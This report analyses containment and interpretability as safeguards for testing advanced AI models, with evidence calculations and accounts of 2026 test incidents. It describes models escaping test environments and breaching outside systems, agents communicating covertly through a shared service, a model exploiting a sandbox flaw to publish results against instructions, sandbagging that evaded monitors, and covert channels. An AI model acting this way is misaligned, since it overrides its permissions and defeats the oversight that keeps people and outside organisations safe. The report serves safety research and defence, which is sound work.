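# Containment and interpretability as safety layers for testing advanced AI models

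## Two kinds of safeguard, and how to count what a test tells us

Containment and interpretability are two kinds of safeguard for testing advanced AI models. Containment is any measure that limits what a model can affect or communicate with, regardless of the model's goals. The usual forms are a sandbox, which is a software environment where the model runs with limited permissions, and an airgap, which is the absence of any network connection between the test system and the outside world. Interpretability methods read or alter a model's internals to learn what it represents and computes. Both safeguards matter a great deal before release, when a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

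A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by trial and error until the network does well at its training tasks. When the trained network processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. The activations change with each input while the weights stay fixed, so a researcher who wants to know how a model is handling a particular question looks mostly at activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make something people can use.

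The same document defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through multi-step tasks, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. It acts through tools, which are programs the model can operate, such as a web browser or a command line. An agent with a command line can delete the wrong files itself, while a chatbot without tools can only tell somebody to delete them.

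Alignment means building or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A misaligned model acts in ways, or pursues aims, that its developers did not intend. Emphasising behaviour leaves a gap, because a model could have a harmful aim and still behave well whenever it expects to be watched. This report calls such a model a concealing model. Behavioural tests judge a model only by its outputs and actions, so a concealing model is hard for them to detect. Detection is harder still when the model has evaluation awareness, which means it recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested.

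### Why a model has to run before anyone can judge it

No one writes down the rules a neural network follows, so researchers cannot look them up. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a general-audience essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. A researcher who wants to know why AlphaZero made a move will not find an idea like controlling the centre in its code, only a vast set of numbers representing connection strengths. Interpretability makes some of those numbers understandable. But to find out whether a new model can break into a computer network, developers still mostly give it one and watch what it does.

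A test also has to resemble real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluation may understate a model's abilities if it allows less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. So testers give the model good tools, and often they also remove protections. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's post about harm from its own tests, explains that the AI company runs such evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring that guard its released models, to measure what the underlying model can do. An hour of good testing can therefore be more dangerous than an hour of ordinary use of the same model after release.

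METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in its post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that powerful AI can cause harm before it reaches customers, contrary to what most product testing assumes. Thieves may steal the weights, which testing before release does little to prevent. Employees may misuse an unreleased model. Agents with unintended goals may sabotage research or copy their own weights off the company's hardware during internal use or even training. METR also points out that a company can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping that use, but the weights can be stolen any time after training has produced them. It therefore wants companies to test models earlier, at the latest before wide internal use.

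How much weight to put on agents with unintended goals is a matter of judgement. METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026* summarises a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working on its own without any person knowing about it. The words "plausibly" and "minimal" limit this claim, and because it concerns only ability and motive, it is weaker than a report that a rogue deployment had happened.

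Testing itself has already caused harm. Anthropic found that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Each model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the environment had left internet access open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were doing their assigned task and mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A test can therefore cause harm without misalignment if a capable model has an open connection and an instruction to attack something. This is a good reason to define containment without reference to what the model intends.

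Some behaviour cannot be tested safely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, considers an AI that has a real opportunity to escape human control when people are relying on it to refuse. The only direct test is to offer the AI that opportunity, and if it escapes, developers don't get a second attempt. They must instead test on safe inputs and infer what would happen on dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think such inferences are hopeless in general. He is quite confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and he notes that the moon landing worked on the first real attempt.

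With AI, the inference gets harder as capability grows, because a more capable model has dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer inputs that are safe to test. In Carlsmith's example, a superintelligence with sufficient hacking ability might be dangerous to run behind most available cybersecurity. He makes an exception for cases where control over the AI's options improves to match its capability. Besides preventing accidents, the strength of containment therefore helps determine how much of a model's behaviour testers can safely observe.

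### Limiting harm and supplying evidence

A safeguard can limit the harm a model does, and it can supply evidence about what the model is like. Risk management in other industries separates these two jobs. The process that Ziosi and colleagues adapt from the international standard ISO 31000 has one stage for analysing a risk (estimating its likelihood and severity) and another for mitigating it (reducing it to an acceptable level). In AI testing, both happen at the same time and often on the same machine, so people can easily credit a safeguard that did one job with having done the other.

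Containment mainly limits harm, while interpretability mainly supplies evidence. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent for a week on a machine with no network connection, then wipes the disk without anybody reading the transcript (the record of what the agent wrote and did). If the isolation held, the agent reached nothing over a network, but the laboratory has learned nothing about the agent's character and cannot tell whether it tried to do harm. Suppose instead that the agent works on the open internet while a probe (a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception) writes its readings to a file. The readings may be excellent evidence, but recording them does not stop the agent from doing harm.

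The Anthropic incidents had the faults of both arrangements. The test environment was not sealed, and nobody had thoroughly reviewed the transcripts that would have shown this. The earliest incident dates from April 2026. Anthropic began a systematic review on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves. The transcripts had contained the evidence all along, but Anthropic found the evidence of the earliest incident roughly three months too late to prevent anything. Anthropic's list of missed precautions includes both kinds of safeguard. Checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have limited harm,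 and monitoring the logs in real time would have supplied evidence while somebody could still act on it.

That last precaution shows why the distinction needs the word "mainly". A sandbox can also produce evidence if it records attempts to reach forbidden addresses, and a probe can also limit harm if it is wired to a switch that halts the run. Some interpretability methods change what a model does by altering its activations, so they intervene as well as measure. It is more useful to ask which of the two jobs a particular set-up does, and how well, than to sort devices into two categories.

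The distinction helps developers avoid mistaking a limit on a model for evidence that it is safe. If a model spends a month in a sandbox and nothing bad happens, how much that shows about its safety depends on what a dangerous model would have done in the same month. A car design with a dangerous fault will probably show it in a crash test, so passing the test is good evidence that the design is safe. The Cold Takes essay gives the contrasting example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won seven Tours de France and seemed unusually clean while the sport was disqualifying his rivals for doping. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used performance-enhancing drugs over the course of his career. Similarly, if a change in training leads a model to behave deceptively less often in tests, the developer may have made it less deceptive or better at deception.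 A test can distinguish these possibilities only to the extent that they lead to different results, and that extent can be expressed as a number.

### Bits of evidence

Let E be a test result, H1 the hypothesis that the model is concealing, and H2 the hypothesis that it is not. The strength of E as evidence for H1 over H2, in bits, is

log₂[P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)]

where P(E|H1) is the probability of the result if the model is concealing. One bit means that the result is twice as likely under H1 as under H2, two bits four times, ten bits about a thousand times. Zero bits means that the result is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind. A negative figure counts in favour of H2. The unit is convenient because bits add: the logarithm of the odds after the test equals the logarithm of the odds before it, plus the bits.

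This measures a result that has already come in. A developer deciding which test to run needs expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a test yields before its result is known. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", the uncertainty is

U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is one bit at 50% and zero at complete certainty. The expected gain is U before the test, minus the average of U after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

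Here is an example with invented rates. A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is concealing. The developer can use a behavioural test, which 98% of concealing models and 99% of other models pass, and a probe, which flags 80% of concealing models and 2% of others.

| Result | If concealing | If not | Evidence | Chance of concealing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes behavioural test | 98% | 99% | 0.015 bits against | 4.95% |
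| Fails behavioural test | 2% | 1% | 1 bit for | 9.5% |
| Probe flags | 80% | 2% | 5.3 bits for | 68% |
| Probe does not flag | 20% | 98% | 2.3 bits against | 1.1% |

Out of a thousand models, 50 would be concealing, and the probe would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 19 of the other 950. So 40 of the 59 flagged models, or 68%, would be concealing. A pass on the behavioural test only lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that a model is concealing from 5% to 4.95%, because nearly all models pass, whether or not they are concealing.

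An initial probability of 5% corresponds to about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. On average, the probe would remove about 0.15 bits, or roughly half of that, and the behavioural test about 0.0003 bits, or roughly a thousandth.

Strong evidence can increase uncertainty. A flag provides 5.3 bits of evidence, but it raises the developer's uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 0.91, because 68% is much closer to 50% than 5% is. The probe still reduces uncertainty on average, because in the other 94% of cases no flag appears and uncertainty falls to about 0.08 bits. A flag justifies a closer look, but how close also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.1%, the same flag raises the probability only to about 4%.

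In the example, a developer repeating the weak test would need more than 150 passes to match one clean probe reading, and each pass would have to be independent evidence. A concealing model's passes would not be independent. If it passes because it recognises the kind of test it is in, it will very likely pass the next test of that kind for the same reason, so the later passes add almost no evidence.

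Bits also don't measure the stakes. A 1.1% chance of concealment might be tolerable in a model that summarises documents but not in one that runs a company's research. Ziosi and colleagues make a related point about current practice, which relies heavily on capability evaluations. These measure what a model can do, which is not enough to measure risk. The calculation also leaves out how well a safeguard limits harm. A perfect airgap adds zero bits to the table, but it may be the only thing that makes it responsible to run either test.

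### Where the rates would have to come from

The main weakness of such calculations is the rates they use. To find out that a probe flags 80% of concealing models, someone needs a set of models known to be concealing, and nobody has one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, examine this problem in detail in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, where an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that more effort alone will not remove the obstacles to collecting them.

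One reason is that an act that looks deceptive may be closer to a reflex than to a deliberate attempt to mislead. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any theory of what predators think. Researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger phrase appears, and such a model may be more like the opossum than like a poker player who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what its target appears to believe. A detector that works on reflexive behaviour might not work on deliberate deception.

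Another is role-play. MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer and surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is any more deceptive than an actor's lines. When they asked the model to guess the job of someone who would write such prompts, it very often guessed AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that the question itself may lead the model to detect that the scenario is artificial, so the result does not show whether it had detected this when it gave the false answer.

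A prompt can also change what a model believes. The same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim in ordinary conversation. An experimenter who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini gives its right name elsewhere would probably be mislabelling a sincere answer.

There are ways around some of these problems, and Smith and colleagues think several are worth pursuing. Experimenters can take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When a model states there that it intends to deceive, the label is fairly reliable. But this method counts a model as honest if it deceives without writing that down, as a model skilled at concealment probably would. Experimenters can also train a model to deceive, which seems to supply the known case that the calculation requires,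 because they know what they trained for. Smith and colleagues reply that a model's motives and beliefs are about as hard to establish after such training as before it. Even if that is too pessimistic, the resulting rate would describe models trained to conceal, and the worry is about models that came to conceal in some other way.

Small samples would be a problem even with perfect labels. If a laboratory somehow had ten models known for certain to be concealing something, and its probe flagged eight, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's true detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%.

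The conclusions depend on the probe's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose the probe learned to detect something that accompanies role-play, and flags only 20% of real concealing models instead of 80%, with false alarms still at 2%. A clean reading would look the same to the developer, but it would lower the probability of concealment from 5% to 4.1% instead of 1.1%, and the expected information gain would drop from 0.15 bits to about 0.02.

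The behavioural test's rates are guesses too. Smith and colleagues note that many of the difficulties they describe apply equally to methods that never look inside a model, such as asking it follow-up questions. The 98% in the example is based on the assumption that concealing models rarely slip up. If they slipped up half the time, the behavioural test's expected gain would be about 0.09 bits, compared with 0.02 for the weaker probe, and the ranking of the two tests would reverse.

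## Containment and what it can guarantee

Containment offers a guarantee that does not depend on estimating how often models that conceal something reveal it by mistake. If a machine has no network connection, no program on it can send a message over a network, whether the program is honest, deceptive or confused. This guarantee holds only if the machine really has no connection and, more generally, if the hardware and software around the model work correctly. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Stronger containment blocks more actions or has a smaller trusted computing base.

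### Degrees of isolation

The lightest form of containment is a process sandbox. The agent runs as a program on an ordinary computer, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, decides which files, devices and connections the program can use. This can stop an agent from reading the testers' private files or altering the test's records. But the sandbox depends on the kernel, which the agent shares with every other program on the machine. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and had existed for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it. Some developers therefore put another layer of software between the agent and the kernel. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes using one such layer, gVisor, for some higher-risk tasks.

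A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the imitation. This isolation depends on the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, and on the physical chips, which the agent and the hypervisor normally share.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for models that might study their own container in order to escape. Its main target is the sharing of hardware between a hypervisor and the program it contains. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor's work leaves traces in the shared hardware, and the program can sometimes infer secrets from them, a leak known as a side channel. Guillotine would give the model its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network, a disk or even a graphics chip, the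 model would have to write a request into a small shared area, and the hypervisor would examine the request before acting on it. The hypervisor could also pause the model, read its memory, and prevent it from adding new executable code while it runs.

Guillotine also has physical safeguards, ranging from a device that disconnects the network cables to flooding the data centre. A model could run at any of six levels of isolation. At the level named "severed", the model can't use any channel, but its cores stay powered so that the hypervisor can examine its memory. This would suit testing well, although Mickens and colleagues designed the system for models already in use.

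The proposal still leaves a lot in the trusted computing base: the hypervisor's code, the chips, the physical safeguards, and a detector that judges whether the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove the hypervisor's code correct, which other researchers have done for small hypervisors. They only partly trust the human administrators, so several of them must vote on important decisions. They sketch some possible detectors but treat the detector as a black box, so Guillotine would enforce the detector's judgments without helping to make them correct.

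A network perimeter controls traffic between a group of machines and everything outside. OpenAI's infrastructure post describes the standard approach, which is to block all outgoing connections by default and permit only those on an approved list. Even an agent that had taken over its whole machine could not then reach most of the internet. But this protection depends on the security of every approved service and on correctly configured filters. If an agent can take control of an approved service, it can use that service's connections too.

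An airgap removes the network connection, so there are no filters to misconfigure. People still have to carry software in and results out, and what they read may persuade them to do something unwise. An airgap also doesn't protect the test's records on the isolated machine, so the test still needs a sandbox.

Companies resist airgaps mainly because of their cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that airgapping AI data centres would require stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would justify it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls "airgap" an underspecified term that hides the compromises needed for systems as connected as AI services. People do use the word loosely, which is a reason to check whether a particular system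 has an outside connection. If it does, it is behind a perimeter rather than an airgap.

### Covert channels

A program can leak data from a container even when the obvious routes out are blocked. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, in which a customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a program affects things that other programs can observe, such as how busy the computer is. It could compute hard for one second to send a 1 and rest for one second to send a 0, and an accomplice on the same machine could read the message by timing its own work. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody intended the computer's load to carry information. He distinguished it from legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, which can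 also carry a hidden message.

The main legitimate channel in an AI test is the transcript, which testers cannot close without defeating the purpose of the test. Covert channels are harder to manage because they are the ones designers did not think of as channels, so designers can't list them in advance.

The accomplice could also be another AI agent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, its agents had used a shared service for software packages in May to communicate with one another in ways the company did not expect. Mickens and colleagues consider that a model might even send messages to itself by hiding information in its processor's internal state and reading it back later, so their hypervisor can erase that state. They would also make each Guillotine machine refuse connections from other Guillotine machines, so that dangerous models could not help improve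 each other. That would close the direct route between the machines, but the models could still communicate through an intermediary that both machines can contact.

### A proof that covers every action

Engineers usually gain confidence in a sandbox by looking for flaws and fixing the ones they find. Moon and Varshney want a mathematical proof instead. Their proof concerns the agentic framework, which they call the containment layer. This software turns a model's output into actions. For example, when the model outputs a request to read a file, the framework opens the file and returns its contents.

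They rank safety methods by how many situations a guarantee covers. An empirical guarantee covers only the cases that someone has tested. A distributional guarantee covers a specified distribution of inputs, while a universal guarantee covers every action that the model could take through the interface. They also separate methods that act on the model from methods that act on the software around it:

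| Acts on | Method | Strongest guarantee, per Moon and Varshney |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Adversarial testing | Empirical |
| Model | Interpretability, and monitoring the chain of thought | Empirical |
| Model | Control protocols (procedures for using a possibly hostile model) | Empirical |
| Model | Training on human feedback or written principles | Distributional |
| Model | Altering or interrupting activations during use | Distributional |
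| Container | Sandboxing | Empirical |
| Container | Containment verification | Universal |

Training on human feedback ranks above sandboxing because the ranking reflects how much a method would cover if its assumptions held, not how likely they are to hold. A developer who had to choose between the two for an untested model would still be wise to choose the sandbox.

The guarantee holds for any model because the proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. The proof represents the model as a procedure with no body that can return any action of the permitted type at any time, which specialists in software verification call "havoc". The proof covers every possible sequence of these actions, so it applies equally to a helpful assistant, a model that is hiding something and a random number generator.

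Moon and Varshney describe the containment layer as a machine that moves from state to state. At each step it starts in state s, receives an action a from the model, produces an event e at the boundary (such as opening a file), and ends in state s′. The safety policy is a condition on those four things:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

For example, the condition might be that the layer opens files only inside one particular folder. If the layer rejects an action, that counts as an event in which nothing happens.

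The soundness theorem relates two such machines, a short abstract description of safe behaviour and a more detailed model of the framework's code. It assumes that the abstract machine obeys its policy at every step, whatever actions it receives. It also assumes that each step of the detailed machine matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding event, and that the detailed step obeys its policy whenever the matching abstract step obeys its own. Under these assumptions, the detailed machine obeys its policy at every step, for every possible AI model.

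The proof is by induction. The two machines start in matching states, and each step leaves them in matching states, so every run of the detailed machine has a matching run of the abstract one. Since every abstract run is safe, every detailed run is too.

Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The interface they verified has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace and use only approved tools, and it limits the number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

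The theorem is about a model of the software. Applying it to a real computer requires that every effect the agent can have on the outside world pass through the checked interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can reach a network by some other route, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that route. Moon and Varshney exclude flaws in the operating system and hardware, along with timing and side channels, so the proof does not cover covert channels of the kind Lampson described. They recommend putting a sandbox underneath the verified layer.

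The policy can also be wrong, as happened in their own experiments. Language models wrote the formal specifications, which Dafny then checked. In one set-up, the standard template had no field for the actions that a particular program performed, and the language model left the nearest field empty. A rule such as "every file on this list is inside the folder" is automatically true of an empty list. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three additional quality checks, although the rule covered none of the program's actions.

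The most serious limit for testing dangerous models is probably the width of the interface. A framework with four narrow actions supports a strong guarantee. But if one of those actions is "run any command", the layer can confirm only that the model asked to run a command, not what the command will do. Testers who want to know whether a model can break into computers have to give it something close to a full command line. Containment verification is therefore weakest in hacking tests, where good containment matters most, and testers have to rely mostly on the sandbox.

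### Why honesty is outside the guarantee

Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and non-deception outside the scope of their method. This follows from the form of the policy, whose condition Π can refer only to the action, the event, and the states before and after. The containment layer usually lacks the facts needed to determine whether a statement is true. Deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which the proof leaves out by design.

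Suppose two models each inspect a program and write "I found no security flaws." One found nothing, while the other found a flaw and is keeping it for later. If everything else they did was the same, the actions, events and states are identical, so any policy based on these must permit both statements or forbid both.

A containment layer can sometimes verify that a message is true, if the message contains its own evidence. For example, if a model may send only mathematical proofs in a formal language, the layer can run a proof checker and reject the invalid ones. This check can't rule out deception, because the model could send a valid proof while hiding a more important result.

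A containment guarantee that covers every model provides no evidence about a particular model's aims, because if the guarantee holds, no model can cause a forbidden event, whether or not it is concealing its aims.

Moon and Varshney also claim that no method that acts on the model can give a universal guarantee, because every such method depends on learned behaviour. This seems right for the methods in their table when applied to today's large models, but it is too strong as a general principle. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, and we can prove things about functions. For example, a language model's last step scores each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If an engineer permanently removes one of these entries, the model cannot produce it, whatever the input. This change to the model gives a universal guarantee, although a nearly useless one, since the model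 can express the same idea in other words.

A more practical case is BEAVER, a method that Moon and Varshney cite. It calculates bounds on how far a language model's outputs satisfy certain constraints, such as not leaking personal information. The bounds hold only for specified inputs, but they are proofs about the model's outputs, not just test results. Such proofs cannot yet go further because nobody knows how to write "does not deceive" as a condition on a model's weights, or how to check such a condition for every input when the model has hundreds of billions of weights.

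The comparison also favors containment too much, because containment's guarantee is conditional too. Like a verified layer, an airgap is universal in that it blocks every network message whatever the model does, but only if there really is no connection. In both cases someone has to establish that the condition holds for a physical machine, and Moon and Varshney's theorem does not establish that.

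Their best reply is that their condition concerns ordinary code, so a sandbox with no holes will still have none as models improve, whereas a more capable model's honesty is harder to verify. But few sandboxes have no holes, and a better model is more likely to find the ones that exist. OpenAI reported that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, while a newer one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, the newer model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish its results on a public website. Its instructions were to post them only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's own instructions called for publication. The flaw may have been there all along but not mattered until a model looked for it.

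### The failures of 2026

Several AI companies reported in 2026 that models under test had reached systems outside the test. In some cases a barrier was missing or misconfigured, so these cases are weak evidence of how a correctly built barrier would perform. A model that gets through a barrier its builders had good reason to think sound is more worrying, because more careful setup would not have prevented it.

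The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened because the internet connection was open by mistake. No model had to overcome a barrier, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a real barrier would have held. They do show that a company can mistakenly believe for months that a barrier is in place.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September was also mostly a configuration error. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), citing OpenAI's account, reports that a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool found nothing useful, the model tried other routes, and a misconfigured network service let it send questions to a public chatbot. A correctly configured perimeter would have blocked this, and OpenAI responded by restricting the service and adding blocks in two independent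 layers. The case differs from Anthropic's in that the model's direct attempts to get out had failed, and it found the misconfiguration because it kept looking.

A second safeguard failed on the same day. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and somebody had to cancel it by hand about two and a half hours later.

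Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The evaluation had given the agents no direct internet access. OpenAI's technical report attributes the escape to a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service. A checklist of known problems would not have caught that flaw, so this is the clearest of the three cases of models overcoming a barrier by their own ability.

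But the barrier as a whole was not sound. Dubach sums up the design fault on his personal blog: "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." The agents could contact the service and the service could contact the outside world, so a single flaw was enough to give the agents Internet access. OpenAI also had warnings. Its agents had used the same service to communicate in May, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Dubach dates the first recovered action to 9 July and says Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

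Another setup error occurred outside OpenAI. The agents ran code in sandboxes hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had published an access point that anyone on the internet could use without authentication, and that Modal's own isolation had held, as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Modal has an obvious interest in this account, but it is specific enough for others to check.

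Only one of the three cases involved an unknown flaw in the barrier, and even there a better design would probably have contained the damage. In all three, the weak point was a connection that someone had permitted or had left open by mistake. This fits the idea that the network perimeter is the hardest degree of isolation to get right, since it depends on many separate decisions. But three incidents are a small sample, and they include only cases that somebody noticed. The accounts also come largely from the companies, and a wrong setting is a less alarming explanation for them to give than a model that can defeat good security.

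Set-up faults are also hard to eliminate, even when a company tries. After the July incident, OpenAI paused runs of its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work case by case, which it says greatly set back its research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and began separating riskier work from the internet, so that an agent that took over one service would not automatically gain wider access. The September incident happened about a month later.

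### Training without the live internet

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models and run most of its evaluations without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and so need different treatment from models that customers use. OpenAI had resumed frontier training on 1 October, after the pause that followed the September incident.

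In place of the live web, OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world", a large stored collection of indexed web pages. The models can still practise searching, browsing and using applications, but on copies. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) adds that agents can communicate only with other authorised agents. The stored pages may make tests less realistic, but they simplify containment because any contact with a live website is a violation, so a filter doesn't have to distinguish acceptable visits from unacceptable ones.

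*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers a complete airgap unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Diario TI lists the layers that OpenAI combines instead: restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters, divisions within the network, and systems that halt a run when they detect dangerous activity. The remaining connections are the same type of weak point as in the incidents, but there should be fewer to check. Kitson also reports that Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

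Containment covers only part of a model's development and use. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for sandboxed environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model internally. A product that browses the web for its users cannot be kept offline. Engadget notes that OpenAI has not said what improvements would lead it to restore wider access during training.

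Published examples of containment holding under serious attack are scarce, and OpenAI's tests come closest. OpenAI built teams of agents on its models with the strongest hacking skills, gave them the code and configuration details of isolated copies of its infrastructure, and told them to break through the barriers. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and ways for isolated agents to communicate, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors.

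That is a partial success, because the words "easily" and "while hiding" do not rule out a difficult route or one that the monitors would have noticed. OpenAI chose the attackers and reported the result, and according to Diario TI, outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes. However, the attackers had inside information that a model in training would not normally have, and they used hundreds of billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Their failure to find an easy hidden route under those conditions is better evidence than an ordinary week without an incident.

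Containment also held when Moon and Varshney tested their finished software. They fed it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The test checked that the software matches the proof, but it provides little evidence about effect exclusivity because nothing in the test tried to get around the interface.

Even a perfect record of failed attacks supports a weaker conclusion than it might seem to. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest escape rate r that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

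(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives r of roughly 3/n. So 300 failed attempts rule out only escape rates above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a developer who ran a thousand similar agents should expect about ten escapes. The attempts are not independent either, since copies of one model will tend to overlook the same flaws.

The calculation also applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models may find weaknesses that its current ones missed. It has reserved computing power to attack its own barriers continuously and now uses the results when deciding whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead.

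## What a model's behaviour inside a sandbox reveals

When OpenAI's agents attacked copies of the company's infrastructure, they tested the barriers and also gave evidence of their own abilities, since each flaw they found proved that they could find flaws of that kind. Behavioural tests work best for measuring ability, because a model can't fake a success that testers can check.

### Abilities, errors and open habits

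Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark is a typical ability test, in which a model has to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that are already public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, found 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model may have read about some of these flaws in training, which would inflate the score. But an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox and works closely with Anthropic, said the new model also roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's own scans.

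A low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test results the company published with its flagship model in September, reports that Astra could sandbag on request in ways that escaped monitors built to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it does mean that a test score, high or low, shows only what a model can do at least.

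Contained tests also work well for finding errors and bad habits that a model does not try to hide. In one test, OpenAI set tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the model's final message left this out. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, left it out ten times as often as Astra. In another test, the models met a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra finished training, so Astra cannot have practised on it.

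These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards and chose many of the tasks because they tend to provoke bad behaviour. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more informative than looking at either model's rate alone.

Carlsmith is optimistic about how far this kind of work can go. Controlled experiments on people are slow, expensive and ethically restricted, yet behaviour is still the main thing we go on when we decide whom to trust. Testers can run an AI through an enormous range of safe situations at computer speed and change one detail at a time until they find the one that matters. (He adds that this might be wrong if the AI has moral status.)

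Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it in difficult simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to depend on how Astra interprets its permissions.

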